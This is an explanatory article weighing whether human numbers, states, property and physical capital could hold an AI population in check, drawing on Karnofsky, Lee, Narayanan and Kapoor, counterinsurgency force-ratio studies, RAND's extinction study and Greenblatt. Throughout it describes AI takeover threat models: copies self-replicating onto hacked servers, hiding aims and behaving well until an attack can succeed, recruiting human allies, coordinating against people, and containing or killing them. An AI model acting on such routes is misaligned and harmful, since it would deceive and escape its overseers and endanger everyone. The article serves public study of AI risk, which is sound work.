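# Whether human numbers, institutions and physical capital could hold a large AI population in check

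## The argument from AI numbers and the reply from human advantages

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain decisive power over human affairs and people cannot take it back. Much of the older writing about it concerned a single machine vastly more intelligent than any person. Another argument is that AI systems no more capable than people might overpower humanity if enough of them ran at once, since developers can copy software. Critics reply that humans already number eight billion, have armed states and courts, and own the world's land, power stations, factories and weapons. The two sides disagree about how much these advantages would help, and for how long.

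Here, the AI population means all the copies of AI systems running at one time, counting each copy as a worker. Compute means the chips and data centers they run on. A counterweight is anything humans have that would make them harder for an AI population to overpower. The incumbency advantage is the benefit humans get from already holding territory, institutions, machines and weapons. A rogue AI is a system acting outside the control of its developers and users.

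### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, set out the argument from numbers in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes. By "defeat" he means that AI systems kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He assumes that the systems coordinate against humanity, without addressing why they would. He also assumes that each system can do only roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do, so his argument doesn't depend on superintelligent machines with what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called "cognitive superpowers".

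The first step of the argument is that training such a system takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates the computation that transformative AI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain. He assumed about 10^30 FLOP (single arithmetic operations) for training and about 10^14 FLOP per second for running one copy. At that rate, the computation used for training could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same amount of computation again to run several hundred million copies for a year each. Karnofsky put this at over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population of about five billion.

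That last figure rests on assumptions made at the time, that the system arrives around 2036 and that a copy costs a tenth of Cotra's central estimate to run. Karnofsky acknowledged that Cotra was setting bounds rather than predicting one system from one giant training run. A developer might also prefer fewer copies of a larger model. Karnofsky's argument depends only on the number's rough size.

A workforce equal to 5–10% of humanity's would still be outnumbered, so the argument depends mostly on its second step, growth. As Cold Takes describes it, the copies do the work of well-paid people such as engineers, scientists and quantitative traders. They use their earnings to rent or buy more hardware, which runs more copies, and the population could quickly reach billions. Some of them also research ways to run more copies on the same chips, which makes the growth self-reinforcing. The result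 might be a "virtual economy" at least as large as the human one. Karnofsky compares the situation to a huge and fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who want to bring down civilization and can reach it only through the internet. He thinks that would worry us, and that the AI case should too.

He thinks restraint in building AI would not remove the problem. If people ran human-level AI on only a small fraction of the world's computers, the rest would be what the researcher Carl Shulman calls "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One system that broke into enough servers to copy itself could start the same process.

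### The four holdings

Growth on this scale needs chips, electricity, buildings and permission, and humans initially control all of these. The strongest version of the reply points to four human advantages. The first is people themselves, who are numerous, scattered and able to refuse. The second is the state, which alone may lawfully use or license violence within its territory and has soldiers and police to enforce that rule. The third is law and property, since land, servers and bank accounts have legal owners, and permits and contracts leave records. The fourth is physical capital, such as power stations and shipyards, which nobody can copy like a file.

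Human numbers, institutions and physical capital protect one another, as the journalist Timothy B. Lee showed in a reply to Karnofsky in the comments under one of his Understanding AI articles. He imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers that wants a military able to overpower civilization. A large factory needs a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive. The factory also needs skilled workers, who will work out what they are building, and some of them will report it. Building on a remote island would avoid suspicious neighbors, but the island would have no port or airport, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could make small arms but not the heavy equipment that a global war requires. Lee allowed that a superintelligence might think of something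 he had not, but he expected that any non-state actor attempting this would "get noticed and stopped" long before it became a global threat.

Increasing Lee's million workers to Karnofsky's several hundred million removes few of these obstacles, because none of them comes from a shortage of remote workers. But the obstacles depend on the AI being a newcomer that builds from nothing and has something to hide. If an AI system designs and runs a factory for a lawful human owner, for example, the factory already has its permit.

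Lee made the general point in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, his 2025 Understanding AI review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argued that chess misleads people about intelligence because both players start with equal pieces, so a small difference in skill can settle the game. A rogue AI would start with a "massive material disadvantage" against governments and large corporations. He gave the example of Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Alan Turing, whose discoveries helped to win the Second World War but who came out of it without significant political power. Governments had the means to enrich uranium and intercept messages, and politicians less brilliant than the scientists stayed in charge. The example supports the claim that insight needs resources behind it. It is weaker evidence about a hostile AI workforce of hundreds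 of millions, since these scientists were few and worked for the governments that held power.

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute, described a study of AI extinction risk in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). He and two colleagues started from the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed for AI to wipe out. They concluded that it would be very hard, though not impossible, for AI to cause human extinction. An AI would succeed only if it had all four of these: the objective of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help it while concealing its own actions until it had succeeded, and the ability to keep operating without human support.

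Vermeer tested for the death of every human being and did not count societal collapse. Karnofsky's "defeat" includes containment, which leaves people alive, so both could be right. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that works on extinction risk, raised this difference in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It argued that loss of control would come first, and that an AI in control would not need to cause extinction quickly.

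Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued in a 2025 reply to the scenario *AI 2027* that people would be better protected against attack than the scenario depicts.

### Karnofsky's answers on unplugging, bodies and allies

Cold Takes briefly anticipates several of these objections. Karnofsky writes that unplugging the servers would make things harder for the AI systems, but he takes little comfort in this because they could obtain servers that are safe from shutdown. For instance, they could have human allies rent servers, or fake normal work on a company's machines while doing something else. He calls such a protected base an "AI headquarters".

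He says that AI systems without bodies could still recruit people, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and earn the money to pay for both. He expects some warning signs before an attack, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people quickly go from "not fighting" to "fighting" once they see a chance of success.

Karnofsky's answer on the balance of power is the one most open to dispute. The objection is that if many companies and governments have AI, no single system can bring down the rest. Karnofsky calls this reasonable for many stories about new military technology. But he thinks that if AI systems coordinate and share goals that differ from humanity's, the outcome depends on the total resources of AI against those of humans. Lee, in his Understanding AI review, expects rival laboratories to have similar models within months and people to be able to give copies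 different goals. He expects the contest to be between the best AI and humans advised by the second-best. The two disagree about which side the other AI systems would take, and Karnofsky mostly assumes his answer. In a footnote he suggests that AI systems could coordinate by opening email accounts and writing to each other, but he gives no reason there why they would.

### AI as normal technology

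*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, makes the fullest case for institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. In their account, what matters is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Capability can lead to power, which can lead to loss of control. People who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that capable systems will become powerful, so they concentrate on giving them the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would intervene earlier, by keeping capable systems from acquiring that much power.

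Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, because a new method has to become a product and organizations then have to change how they work to use it. Electric power did not show up in productivity statistics until nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their plants around it. Adoption is even slower where errors have serious consequences. In earlier work, they compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting criminal risk, and found that most still used decades-old statistical techniques.

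In the meantime, they predict, more and more human work will consist of controlling AI. The tools are familiar from other fields: audits, live monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a threshold, and "least privilege", the security rule that a program gets access only to what its task requires. A system would have to perform reliably on minor tasks before anyone gave it consequential ones, and financial controls and safety regulations would add further safeguards. They class catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developers' intent with disastrous results, as a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could settle whether it is.

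The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes what its authors consider the median outcome, and they say they do not know what would come after it. They also exclude military AI, which is a large omission for the question of counterweights because armed force is one of the four holdings.

### Open conflict and gradual disempowerment

The reply has to address two different cases. In open conflict, AI systems act together against humans, and humans know it. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence as AI replaces them step by step in work, administration and decision-making, without any attack or revolt. The term "gradual disempowerment" comes from a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. One of its co-authors drew the same contrast in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, published by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, writing that disempowerment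 could come quickly through a rogue AI or build up over time.

Human advantages that are strong against a hostile AI can be weak when people lawfully hand work over to AI. An army that could storm a data center has no target if voters, shareholders and ministers have each chosen, for good reasons, to let software do more of the work. The property law that slows a rogue AI trying to acquire land also helps an owner replace his staff with software. Eight billion people would be hard to defeat in a conflict, but in peacetime their numbers give them leverage only as long as somebody needs their labor, taxes or consent.

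Karnofsky's definition of defeat limits his argument to open conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor take gradual dangers, such as inequality, concentration of power and democratic backsliding, more seriously than sudden ones. They attribute the gradual dangers to people and organizations using AI for their own ends, and doubt that these dangers threaten humanity's existence.

The two cases can also combine. In the scenario that Cold Takes treats as the default, companies spread AI through the economy because it is profitable. The systems mostly behave well, their numbers and responsibilities grow, and they attack only when they can succeed. Until then, an observer would have trouble telling this world from one in which no AI systems were planning an attack.

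### Embedding, and the difference between holding and directing

Embedding is the degree to which firms, infrastructure and governments depend on AI to run day to day. It affects all four holdings, because owning an asset does not guarantee being able to direct it when needed. An owner has legal title and perhaps a key to the building, but if software assigns the work, places the orders and reports the results, the owner also needs a way to give instructions without going through that software, staff who can do the work without it, and accurate information about what is going on.

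A commenter at Understanding AI gave the example of an Amazon warehouse where human workers take items off shelves and pack them as a computer system directs. A rogue AI in control of that system could send goods anywhere without the workers knowing, even though Amazon would still own everything in the building. Lee found the example interesting but had trouble seeing how diverted parcels and consumer drones would lead to control of the world. His objection is fair if AI controls only the warehouse, but weaker if people depend on AI in the same way for power grids and weapons. Later in the thread, a writer who is probably Lee agreed that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. He proposed keeping it away from weapons and key infrastructure.

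Researchers disagree about how deeply AI is already embedded. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a study from August 2024 in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, and that the ones who matter are AI laboratories, governments and militaries. It cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and $800 million in US Defense Department contracts with four AI companies in 2025. These figures measure use and do not show whether the users could manage without AI. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot can still treat patients when the chatbot is down, but a hospital that has let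 its software take over scheduling, supply and records may not be able to.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to limit embedding, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth buying. That would weed out unreliable systems, but not the kind Karnofsky describes, which performs well for years and turns on people later. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deception is an engineering problem, and that defenders can examine a system's internals and use other AI to help. They are less confident about having a person approve every decision. In most settings, they write, such review either becomes a rubber stamp or loses out to a less safe competitor. They rely instead on auditing, monitoring and fail-safes, which keep an asset under human direction only if, when a problem is detected, people can still run the asset themselves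 or cope with shutting it down.

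## How many troops it takes to hold a hostile population

An AI population that had defeated human armies would still have eight billion people to deal with. Military planners have long studied this problem on a smaller scale by asking how many soldiers and police it takes to keep order in a country where some inhabitants are fighting whoever is in charge. They often express the answer as a force ratio, the number of security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants of the territory they hold. The count normally includes local police and troops as well as foreign ones.

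### Why occupation uses so much labor

In *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995), the RAND analyst James Quinlivan explained why planners base the number of troops on the number of inhabitants rather than the number of insurgents. In a stability operation, soldiers, paramilitaries and police restore or keep enough order for most routine civil life to go on. To do that, they have to protect people from insurgents and stop them from supplying insurgents, and both jobs grow with the population. Quinlivan cited Richard Clutterbuck, who, writing in 1966 about the British campaign in Malaya, called the idea that it takes 10 to 12 soldiers to tie down one guerrilla a "dangerous illusion". In such a campaign, the troops guarding towns and villages almost always outnumber those hunting guerrillas in the jungle.

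Holding a hostile population takes soldiers at checkpoints, on patrol, outside power stations and in police posts, day and night. Keeping one guard at a post around the clock takes three people on eight-hour shifts, plus more to cover illness and leave, and a guard on one bridge cannot watch the next. Cities add to the difficulty. Quinlivan noted that US forces in Somalia found dense squatter settlements without proper roads extremely hard to patrol.

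Foreign troops also need time at home between tours. If a fraction *f* of an army is deployed on tours of *T* months, each soldier gets *T*(1 − *f*)/*f* months between tours. With a fifth of the force away on six-month tours, that is 24 months. With a third away, it is 12 months, in which soldiers have to recover and retrain for their ordinary duties. Quinlivan calculated that keeping 10 troops per 1,000 inhabitants in a city of one million, a force of only 10,000, could take about a quarter of the US Army's regular infantry battalions. Every infantry soldier in the army would have served there within two years.

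### From postwar Germany to Chechnya

Historical force ratios vary widely. After a policy change in October 1945, the United States set up a constabulary for its zone of occupied Germany with one constable for every 450 Germans, or 2.2 per 1,000. That is close to the ratio for ordinary policing in the United States, which was 2.3 sworn officers per 1,000 people when Quinlivan wrote. Goode (2010) explains in *A Historical Basis for Force Requirements in Counterinsurgency* that so few were enough because the Germans had been soundly defeated and offered essentially no resistance.

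Where people did resist, the numbers were higher. India used 5.7 per 1,000 against Sikh militants in Punjab. Critics accused it of hundreds of disappearances and summary executions there, so harshness did not remove the need for large forces. Britain reached about 20 per 1,000 in Malaya and kept a similar ratio in Northern Ireland for more than 25 years. Police made up about 71,000 of the 111,000 full-time personnel in Malaya, and that total excludes a part-time Home Guard of 210,000. Forces under French command in Algeria peaked at nearly 60 per 1,000, and Russia had more than 150 per 1,000 in Chechnya in 2003.

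The highest of these ratios is almost 70 times the lowest. A high ratio did not guarantee political success. Goode points out that France won militarily in Algeria and then conceded independence.

### The rule of 20 and the studies that tested it

A 2006 US Army and Marine Corps field manual recommended 20 to 25 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants for counterinsurgency (operations against an armed movement that lives among the population). It described 20 as the usual minimum. Soldiers, officials and journalists adopted this as a rule of thumb, and many credit it to Quinlivan. Goode thinks the manual's range rests at least partly on Quinlivan's observations of Malaya and Northern Ireland, and of the later missions in Bosnia and Kosovo. But Quinlivan's 1995 article covers only six operations, which he called "suggestive rather than definitive", and it does not set 20 as a threshold. He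 regarded sufficient forces as necessary for success but not a guarantee of it.

Kneece, Adesnik and colleagues (2010) found support for the rule in *Force Sizing for Stability Operations*, an Institute for Defense Analyses study for the US Defense Department. They used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of an outcome from one or more variables, to analyze 41 large counterinsurgency campaigns since the Second World War. The estimated chance of success was 50% at 16 troops per 1,000 and 75% at 40. The relationship was statistically significant (p < 0.02).

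These percentages depend heavily on how Kneece and colleagues defined their terms. They counted a campaign as a success if the insurgents did not win militarily, even if the war was indecisive, so their regression is better evidence about avoiding military defeat than about governing a country. They also divided the number of troops by the population of the area where fighting took place, which gives higher ratios than dividing by the whole country's population. They acknowledged that these two choices explain why they found a relationship that other researchers had not. Their tallies are also slightly inconsistent, since one gives four losses among 25 campaigns with more than 20 troops per 1,000 people, while two others together imply seven losses among 26.

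In a study for the Center for Army Analysis, a US Army research agency, Steven Goode instead estimated how many troops it takes to stop insurgent violence from rising and then reverse it. *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II*, from The Dupuy Institute, reports that he used 42 conflicts from the same database and arrived at a minimum of 2.8 per 1,000. The requirement rises with the level of violence and falls when more of the personnel come from the country itself. Goode's 2.8 is a floor for the mildest insurgencies, so it is not an estimate of the same quantity as the field manual's 20.

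The largest study gives the least support to any threshold. Jeffrey Friedman examined 171 campaigns since the First World War, adding data on troop numbers and areas of operation from 400 further sources. Counterinsurgents with more troops per inhabitant tended to do better, but the effect was small. In his model, going from 5 to 80 troops per 1,000 inhabitants raised the probability of success by less than 15 percent, with no distinct change at 20.

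Some researchers think troops per insurgent is a better measure than troops per inhabitant. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat data, examined 83 cases and found that outcomes were clearly correlated with troops per insurgent but not with troops per inhabitant. Governments facing broadly popular insurgencies lost every time they had five or fewer troops per insurgent, and won three-quarters of the time when they had ten or more. The Institute for Defense Analyses and the Center for Army Analysis both rejected this measure because nobody has reliable counts of insurgents. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't make troops per inhabitant a better predictor.

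These disagreements limit what troop ratios can tell us about AI. Far fewer than 20 troops per 1,000 residents might be enough to hold a population that had given up, and 40 or more might be too few if people were still resisting. The ratios can still give a rough idea of scale.

### The calculation for eight billion people

Multiplying each ratio by the world's population gives the following totals.

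| Basis | Personnel per 1,000 | Personnel for eight billion people |
|---|---|---|
| US constabulary in Germany | 2.2 | 17.6 million |
| Center for Army Analysis minimum | 2.8 | 22.4 million |
| 50% chance of success in the regression by Kneece and colleagues | 16 | 128 million |
| Field manual minimum | 20 | 160 million |
| 75% chance of success in the same regression | 40 | 320 million |
| Algeria, peak | about 60 | about 480 million |
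| Chechnya, 2003 | over 150 | over 1.2 billion |

Counting troops per insurgent does not lower the estimate. If one person in a hundred took up arms, there would be 80 million fighters, and ten troops for each would require 800 million troops.

If counted as troops, Karnofsky's several hundred million AI copies would be enough for most rows of the table. But copies that work only through computers would need a robot or a cooperative human at every post that requires a physical presence, such as a roadblock. For holding a population, the number of copies therefore matters less than the number of robots and humans they can direct.

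The calculation also assumes that people resist everywhere at once and with similar intensity, which no occupier in these studies faced. Insurgencies usually affect part of a country, and a government can move troops there from quieter areas. If resistance broke out in one region at a time, a much smaller mobile force might deal with each outbreak in turn. Local allies would also reduce the number of outside forces needed. If people did not resist at all, as in gradual disempowerment, the requirement would fall to about the level of ordinary policing, which is already in place.

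Other assumptions make the totals too low. Historical occupiers could usually bring in soldiers and supplies from a home country where nobody was fighting them, but an occupier of the whole world would have no such place unless it first secured one. An AI population hostile to people might also have little to offer in return for cooperation. It could then need more troops, because *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* found that foreign forces relying on coercion needed higher force ratios than those trying to win people's support. Kneece and colleagues applied several methods to possible operations in 54 countries and got estimates that differed by a factor of two or more. Even on mid-range estimates, they thought US ground forces probably could not sustain an operation in several of the more populous countries unless they confined it to part of the territory.

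### Machines in place of soldiers

The soldiers in all these cases were human, and an AI force might need fewer bodies. Some occupation work is mostly watching. Cameras, ground sensors and drones can watch roads and fences, and AI could replace the people who monitor the screens. At a checkpoint, software could check faces and license plates against a list. Automated surveillance might also help with the basic difficulty of counterinsurgency, which is telling who is helping the insurgents.

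Other tasks, such as searching a house, arresting a suspect, breaking up a fight, guarding prisoners or repairing a smashed camera, require a person or machine on site. Surveillance can reduce the number of guards on standby, because a smaller reserve can go wherever the cameras show trouble. This works well when trouble comes in a few places at a time, but the calculation for eight billion assumes it comes everywhere at once, which would require a reserve nearly as large as the force it replaced.

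Ukraine offers recent evidence of machines doing soldiers' work, though at a battlefront and not in an occupied city. Its army is much smaller than Russia's, and drones have made movement near the front extremely dangerous, so it has strong reasons to send machines. Most of the growth in their use has been in transport. Ground robots carried out 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to Ukrainian military data in Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026). They now carry most supplies to forward positions that are too exposed for people to resupply, according to KATC's *Ukraine's ground robots now running 9,000 missions a month*.

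There is less evidence of machines holding ground by themselves. *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026) describes the best-known case, in which Ukrainian officers said that a remote-controlled vehicle with a machine gun held a position for 45 days in late 2025. No soldiers were at the position, but the vehicle needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. *'Robots don't bleed'* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) reports another operation, in which robots and drones captured a position and took prisoners without infantry. The unit's commander said it was the first operation of its kind, but the reporters said this was hard to corroborate.

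Experts disagree about how far robots will replace infantry. Andrii Biletskyi, who commands Ukraine's Third Army Corps, said robots could take up to 30% of infantry off the line of contact in 2026 and perhaps 80% in the near future, according to HotNews.ro's *Ucraina pregătește o nouă revoluție tehnologică pentru forțele sale*. He expected the remaining infantry to become a specialized force for situations machines could not handle. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense research institute, told Kottasová and colleagues that ground drones would probably struggle to hold territory, and compared using them alone to sending tanks without infantry. Kirichenko also argued that drones cannot replace infantry.

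If Biletskyi's higher figure applied to occupation, the 160 million personnel needed at 20 per 1,000 would fall to 32 million, but nobody has shown that it does. A robot at a front-line position can treat almost anyone who approaches as an enemy, and it succeeds if nobody gets past. An occupier that wants a working town has to let thousands of people past every day and stop only a few of them. The Ukrainian cases show that a machine can keep people out of a place for some weeks, but they are much weaker evidence that it can control the people who live there.

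They do suggest that an AI population could readily supply operators for these machines, which still need people to control them, often from miles away. But the AI population would run short of vehicles, ammunition and the physical labor to maintain them. Taking over most front-line supply work in Ukraine alone would require 150,000 to 200,000 ground vehicles a year, according to Srugim's *צבא של רובוטים*, an Israeli news report from 2026.

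### A victor that does not need to govern

All of these ratios describe forces trying to keep a society running. Quinlivan wrote that the objective was "not to destroy an enemy but to provide security for residents", a passage that Washington Examiner's *Force Size and Stability Operations* (2006) reprinted. An occupier does this because it wants something from the inhabitants, such as taxes, labor, or a friendly government that will let it leave. An AI population might want none of these. It could guard only the data centers, power stations, mines and factories it used, and leave the rest of the world without police or government. The force it needed would then depend much more on the number of sites and the distances between them than on the number of people outside them.

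A serious objection to using the force ratio as a measure of human safety is that AIs could defeat humans without occupying their territory. Karnofsky counts killing, enslaving or containing people as defeat. Enslavement comes closest to occupation, since somebody has to supervise the slaves. Containment could take fewer troops if it meant only keeping people out of certain places, and killing people does not require governing them. The evidence from Ukraine is more worrying for containment than for occupation, because an armed robot there has reportedly had some success at keeping people out of a place.

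The objection works only if the AI population can do without people, which was also one of Vermeer's conditions for extinction. If people still repair the power lines and run the mines, an AI population has to keep those workers alive and willing to work. It also needs the farms, hospitals and shops that support them, and some way of keeping order in the towns where they live. It might manage this with a small fraction of the world's people and abandon the rest. At 20 security personnel per 1,000 people, controlling 500 million workers and dependents would take 10 million personnel, compared with 160 million for the whole world.

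## Whether numbers and dispersal protect people from attack

An AI population trying to eliminate people, or only to stop them from interfering, would not have to occupy territory, so the force ratios needed for occupation would not limit it. People are numerous and live almost everywhere, so an attack that destroyed every large city would still leave billions alive, at least at first. Whether numbers and dispersal would protect people depends on the kind of attack and on whether protection means survival or continued control.

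### RAND's three scenarios

The most direct test of this idea is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study that Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published in May 2025. Their hypothesis was that people are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed for AI to wipe out, and one convincing scenario would have refuted it. Vermeer explained in Scientific American that they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, and reached a different conclusion on each.

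The hypothesis held up best for nuclear war. The study found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, people are too spread out for the explosions to reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland. This conclusion depends on the size of today's arsenals. On a panel reported by The Debrief, Edward Geist agreed that existing weapons probably could not cause extinction, but thought a country could build an arsenal that plausibly could.

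The study could not determine whether a pathogen was likely to cause extinction, but it "cannot rule out the possibility". Vermeer used arithmetic to show how hard it is to kill everyone. A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave about 800,000 alive. He thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000, an attack would have to kill all but one person in two million.

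The 800,000 survivors would be less secure than the total suggests, since a city of a million would have about 100 of them and no working hospital or water supply. Vermeer's team thought that a deliberate attack could come close to killing everyone it reached. Isolation would still help people, because some communities would cut themselves off once they knew what was happening, and an AI would have to find and kill each one separately.

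Climate change came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Vermeer expects that people could survive ordinary warming by moving, to the poles if necessary. But an actor that deliberately manufactured huge quantities of much more powerful greenhouse gases could leave nowhere habitable. The study calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". Dispersal would not protect people, because everyone shares one atmosphere. They would be protected instead by the size of the industrial effort, which would have to escape international monitoring. Vermeer and colleagues also found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in such a plan, so their best counterexample is a danger from heavy industry more than from AI.

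These verdicts apply to each method on its own. The authors acknowledged that a capable adversary might combine several, so no single method would have to kill nearly everyone. They added that even if enough people survived the attack to recover, the much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe and might die out later. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes surviving for a set period from avoiding extinction in the long run. It also argues that the collapse of civilization does not imply extinction. Some people depend much less than others on modern infrastructure, so anyone predicting extinction has to explain what kills the survivors.

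### The four conditions

The study's four conditions for extinction were that an AI has the objective of causing it, controls key physical systems, can persuade people and conceal its actions, and can survive without human support. Dispersal matters mainly because it makes concealment and survival without people harder. If everyone lived in one place, an AI might need to work in secret only until a single attack, and might not care what happened to its power supply afterwards. Because people are scattered, it would have to keep looking for survivors after the people who run the power stations had died. According to The Sociable, the study expected that the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" at that point. For now, then, AI's dependence on people gives them some protection, but only until machines can run that infrastructure themselves.

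The condition that an AI must want extinction is more doubtful. The study states that extinction would not be plausible in its three scenarios "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". *But why would the AI kill us?* argues, however, that an AI truly indifferent to people would destroy them anyway. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt expects that if AI systems held effectively all power and had no reason to keep people alive, their industrial expansion would kill everyone as a by-product, for instance by wrecking the environment.

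Both claims can be true because they concern different situations. RAND considered an attack on a world that people still run, where an AI would have to work hard and deliberately to kill everyone. Greenblatt considers a world where people can no longer object to what the AI builds. RAND's four conditions therefore apply to extinction by attack, and an AI that had already taken control might not need two of them, the objective and the concealment.

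### Surviving and keeping control

In its reply to RAND, the Existential Risk Observatory argued that those who seize power seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the country's nine million, and was followed by the country's surrender. By contrast, Vermeer's arithmetic concerns extinction, which even killing 99.99% of people would not achieve.

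The comparison makes conquest look too easy. It leaves out the people who died in the days of fighting before the bombing and the five years the Germans then had to garrison the country. The Dutch surrendered because they expected most of their people to live. If people knew that an AI aimed to kill everyone, they would have nothing to gain by surrendering and might fight on. To get them to surrender, the AI would have to hide its aim until they had given up the means to resist.

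If it managed this, the protection that people get from dispersal would mostly disappear. An AI in control would have no need to hurry. It would have billions of years, according to a follow-up comment under the Observatory's post, apparently by the post's author. A remote community can hide from an attack that has to succeed within months, before the power fails, but it has much less chance against an adversary that can search for a century with no rival to interrupt it.

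One commenter objected that the Observatory had changed the question, since losing control does not make nuclear weapons any deadlier and RAND had deliberately asked only about extinction. This is a fair defense of the study. But RAND's result is then evidence only that killing everyone would be very difficult with the methods it examined, not that people would keep their governments, factories or armies. If 800,000 people survived a pandemic, Vermeer's hypothesis would stand, even though no human state would be left to threaten the AI population.

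The Observatory also criticized RAND for considering only three methods, since a system much smarter than the authors might find others. This criticism is a reason to trust the reassuring verdicts less, but it doesn't include a concrete scenario, which several commenters asked the Observatory to provide.

Public arguments about AI risk often don't distinguish extinction from loss of control. "Doom" can mean either, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) noted after a public dispute in September 2026. During that dispute, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment.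 He thinks most people "could die" if that happens. RAND's study bears on Hubinger's estimate and Christiano's claim about deaths, but hardly at all on his claim about loss of control.

Greenblatt tried to quantify the gap. If misaligned AI systems take over, he guesses there is a 25% chance that everyone dies within 300 years as a result. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. The expected share of deaths is therefore 0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35), or about half of the people now living. People lose power even in the cases where some survive. He describes his estimates as coming from low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

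In Greenblatt's estimate, people survive mostly because of the AI's own motivation. Keeping them alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so even a slight concern for them might be enough. Greenblatt thinks such a concern is about 85% likely, while a commenter who accepted much of his reasoning would go no higher than 10–15%. Neither estimate depends on how many people there are or where they live.

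Human strength may raise the death toll. Greenblatt argues that weaker AI systems are more likely to kill large numbers of people, because they would have more trouble taking or keeping power without doing so. If people are strong enough to threaten an AI, it has a reason to reduce their numbers. Strength would still help people if it deterred or defeated a takeover attempt, but they could not count on it to make them safer during an attempt that went ahead.

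### Whether defenses would keep pace

Dispersal protects people without any effort on their part. Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) argues that people could add a great deal to that protection. In the darker of the two endings of *AI 2027*, an AI called Consensus-1 kills most of humanity with biological weapons in mid-2030, and drones hunt down the survivors in bunkers and on submarines. Buterin objects that the scenario makes the leading AI enormously powerful while everyone else's defenses stay about the same. Yet in the same scenario, medicine cures cancer and aging by 2029. He writes that if the strongest AI can cover the land with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

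Buterin's main example is airborne disease. Epidemiologists measure how contagious a disease is by R0, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak dies away if that number falls below one. Buterin supposes that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate detection and quarantine by 3, and modestly stronger immune defenses by 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18. He gives a range of 10 to 20 and says this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. The R0 of measles is usually estimated at about 12 to 18, so a cut at the bottom of his range would not quite be enough. His factors are also guesses, and they apply to diseases that nobody designed to get past these defenses.

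He thinks that if such an attack were likely to fail in part, an AI that already held a powerful position would have reason not to risk it. He doesn't claim that people would come through the attack well. His argument works only if the survivors could do the AI some harm, or if the AI would lose something by failing.

Buterin names three preconditions. Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security, and Consensus-1 must not control all of them. Consensus-1 must also be unable to hack every country's defenses at once. Finally, it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. He thinks the first condition may or may not hold. On the second, he expects software security to favor defenders eventually, because developers can use the same AI tools as attackers to find flaws before they release their code. He admits that this is more optimistic than the mainstream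 expert view.

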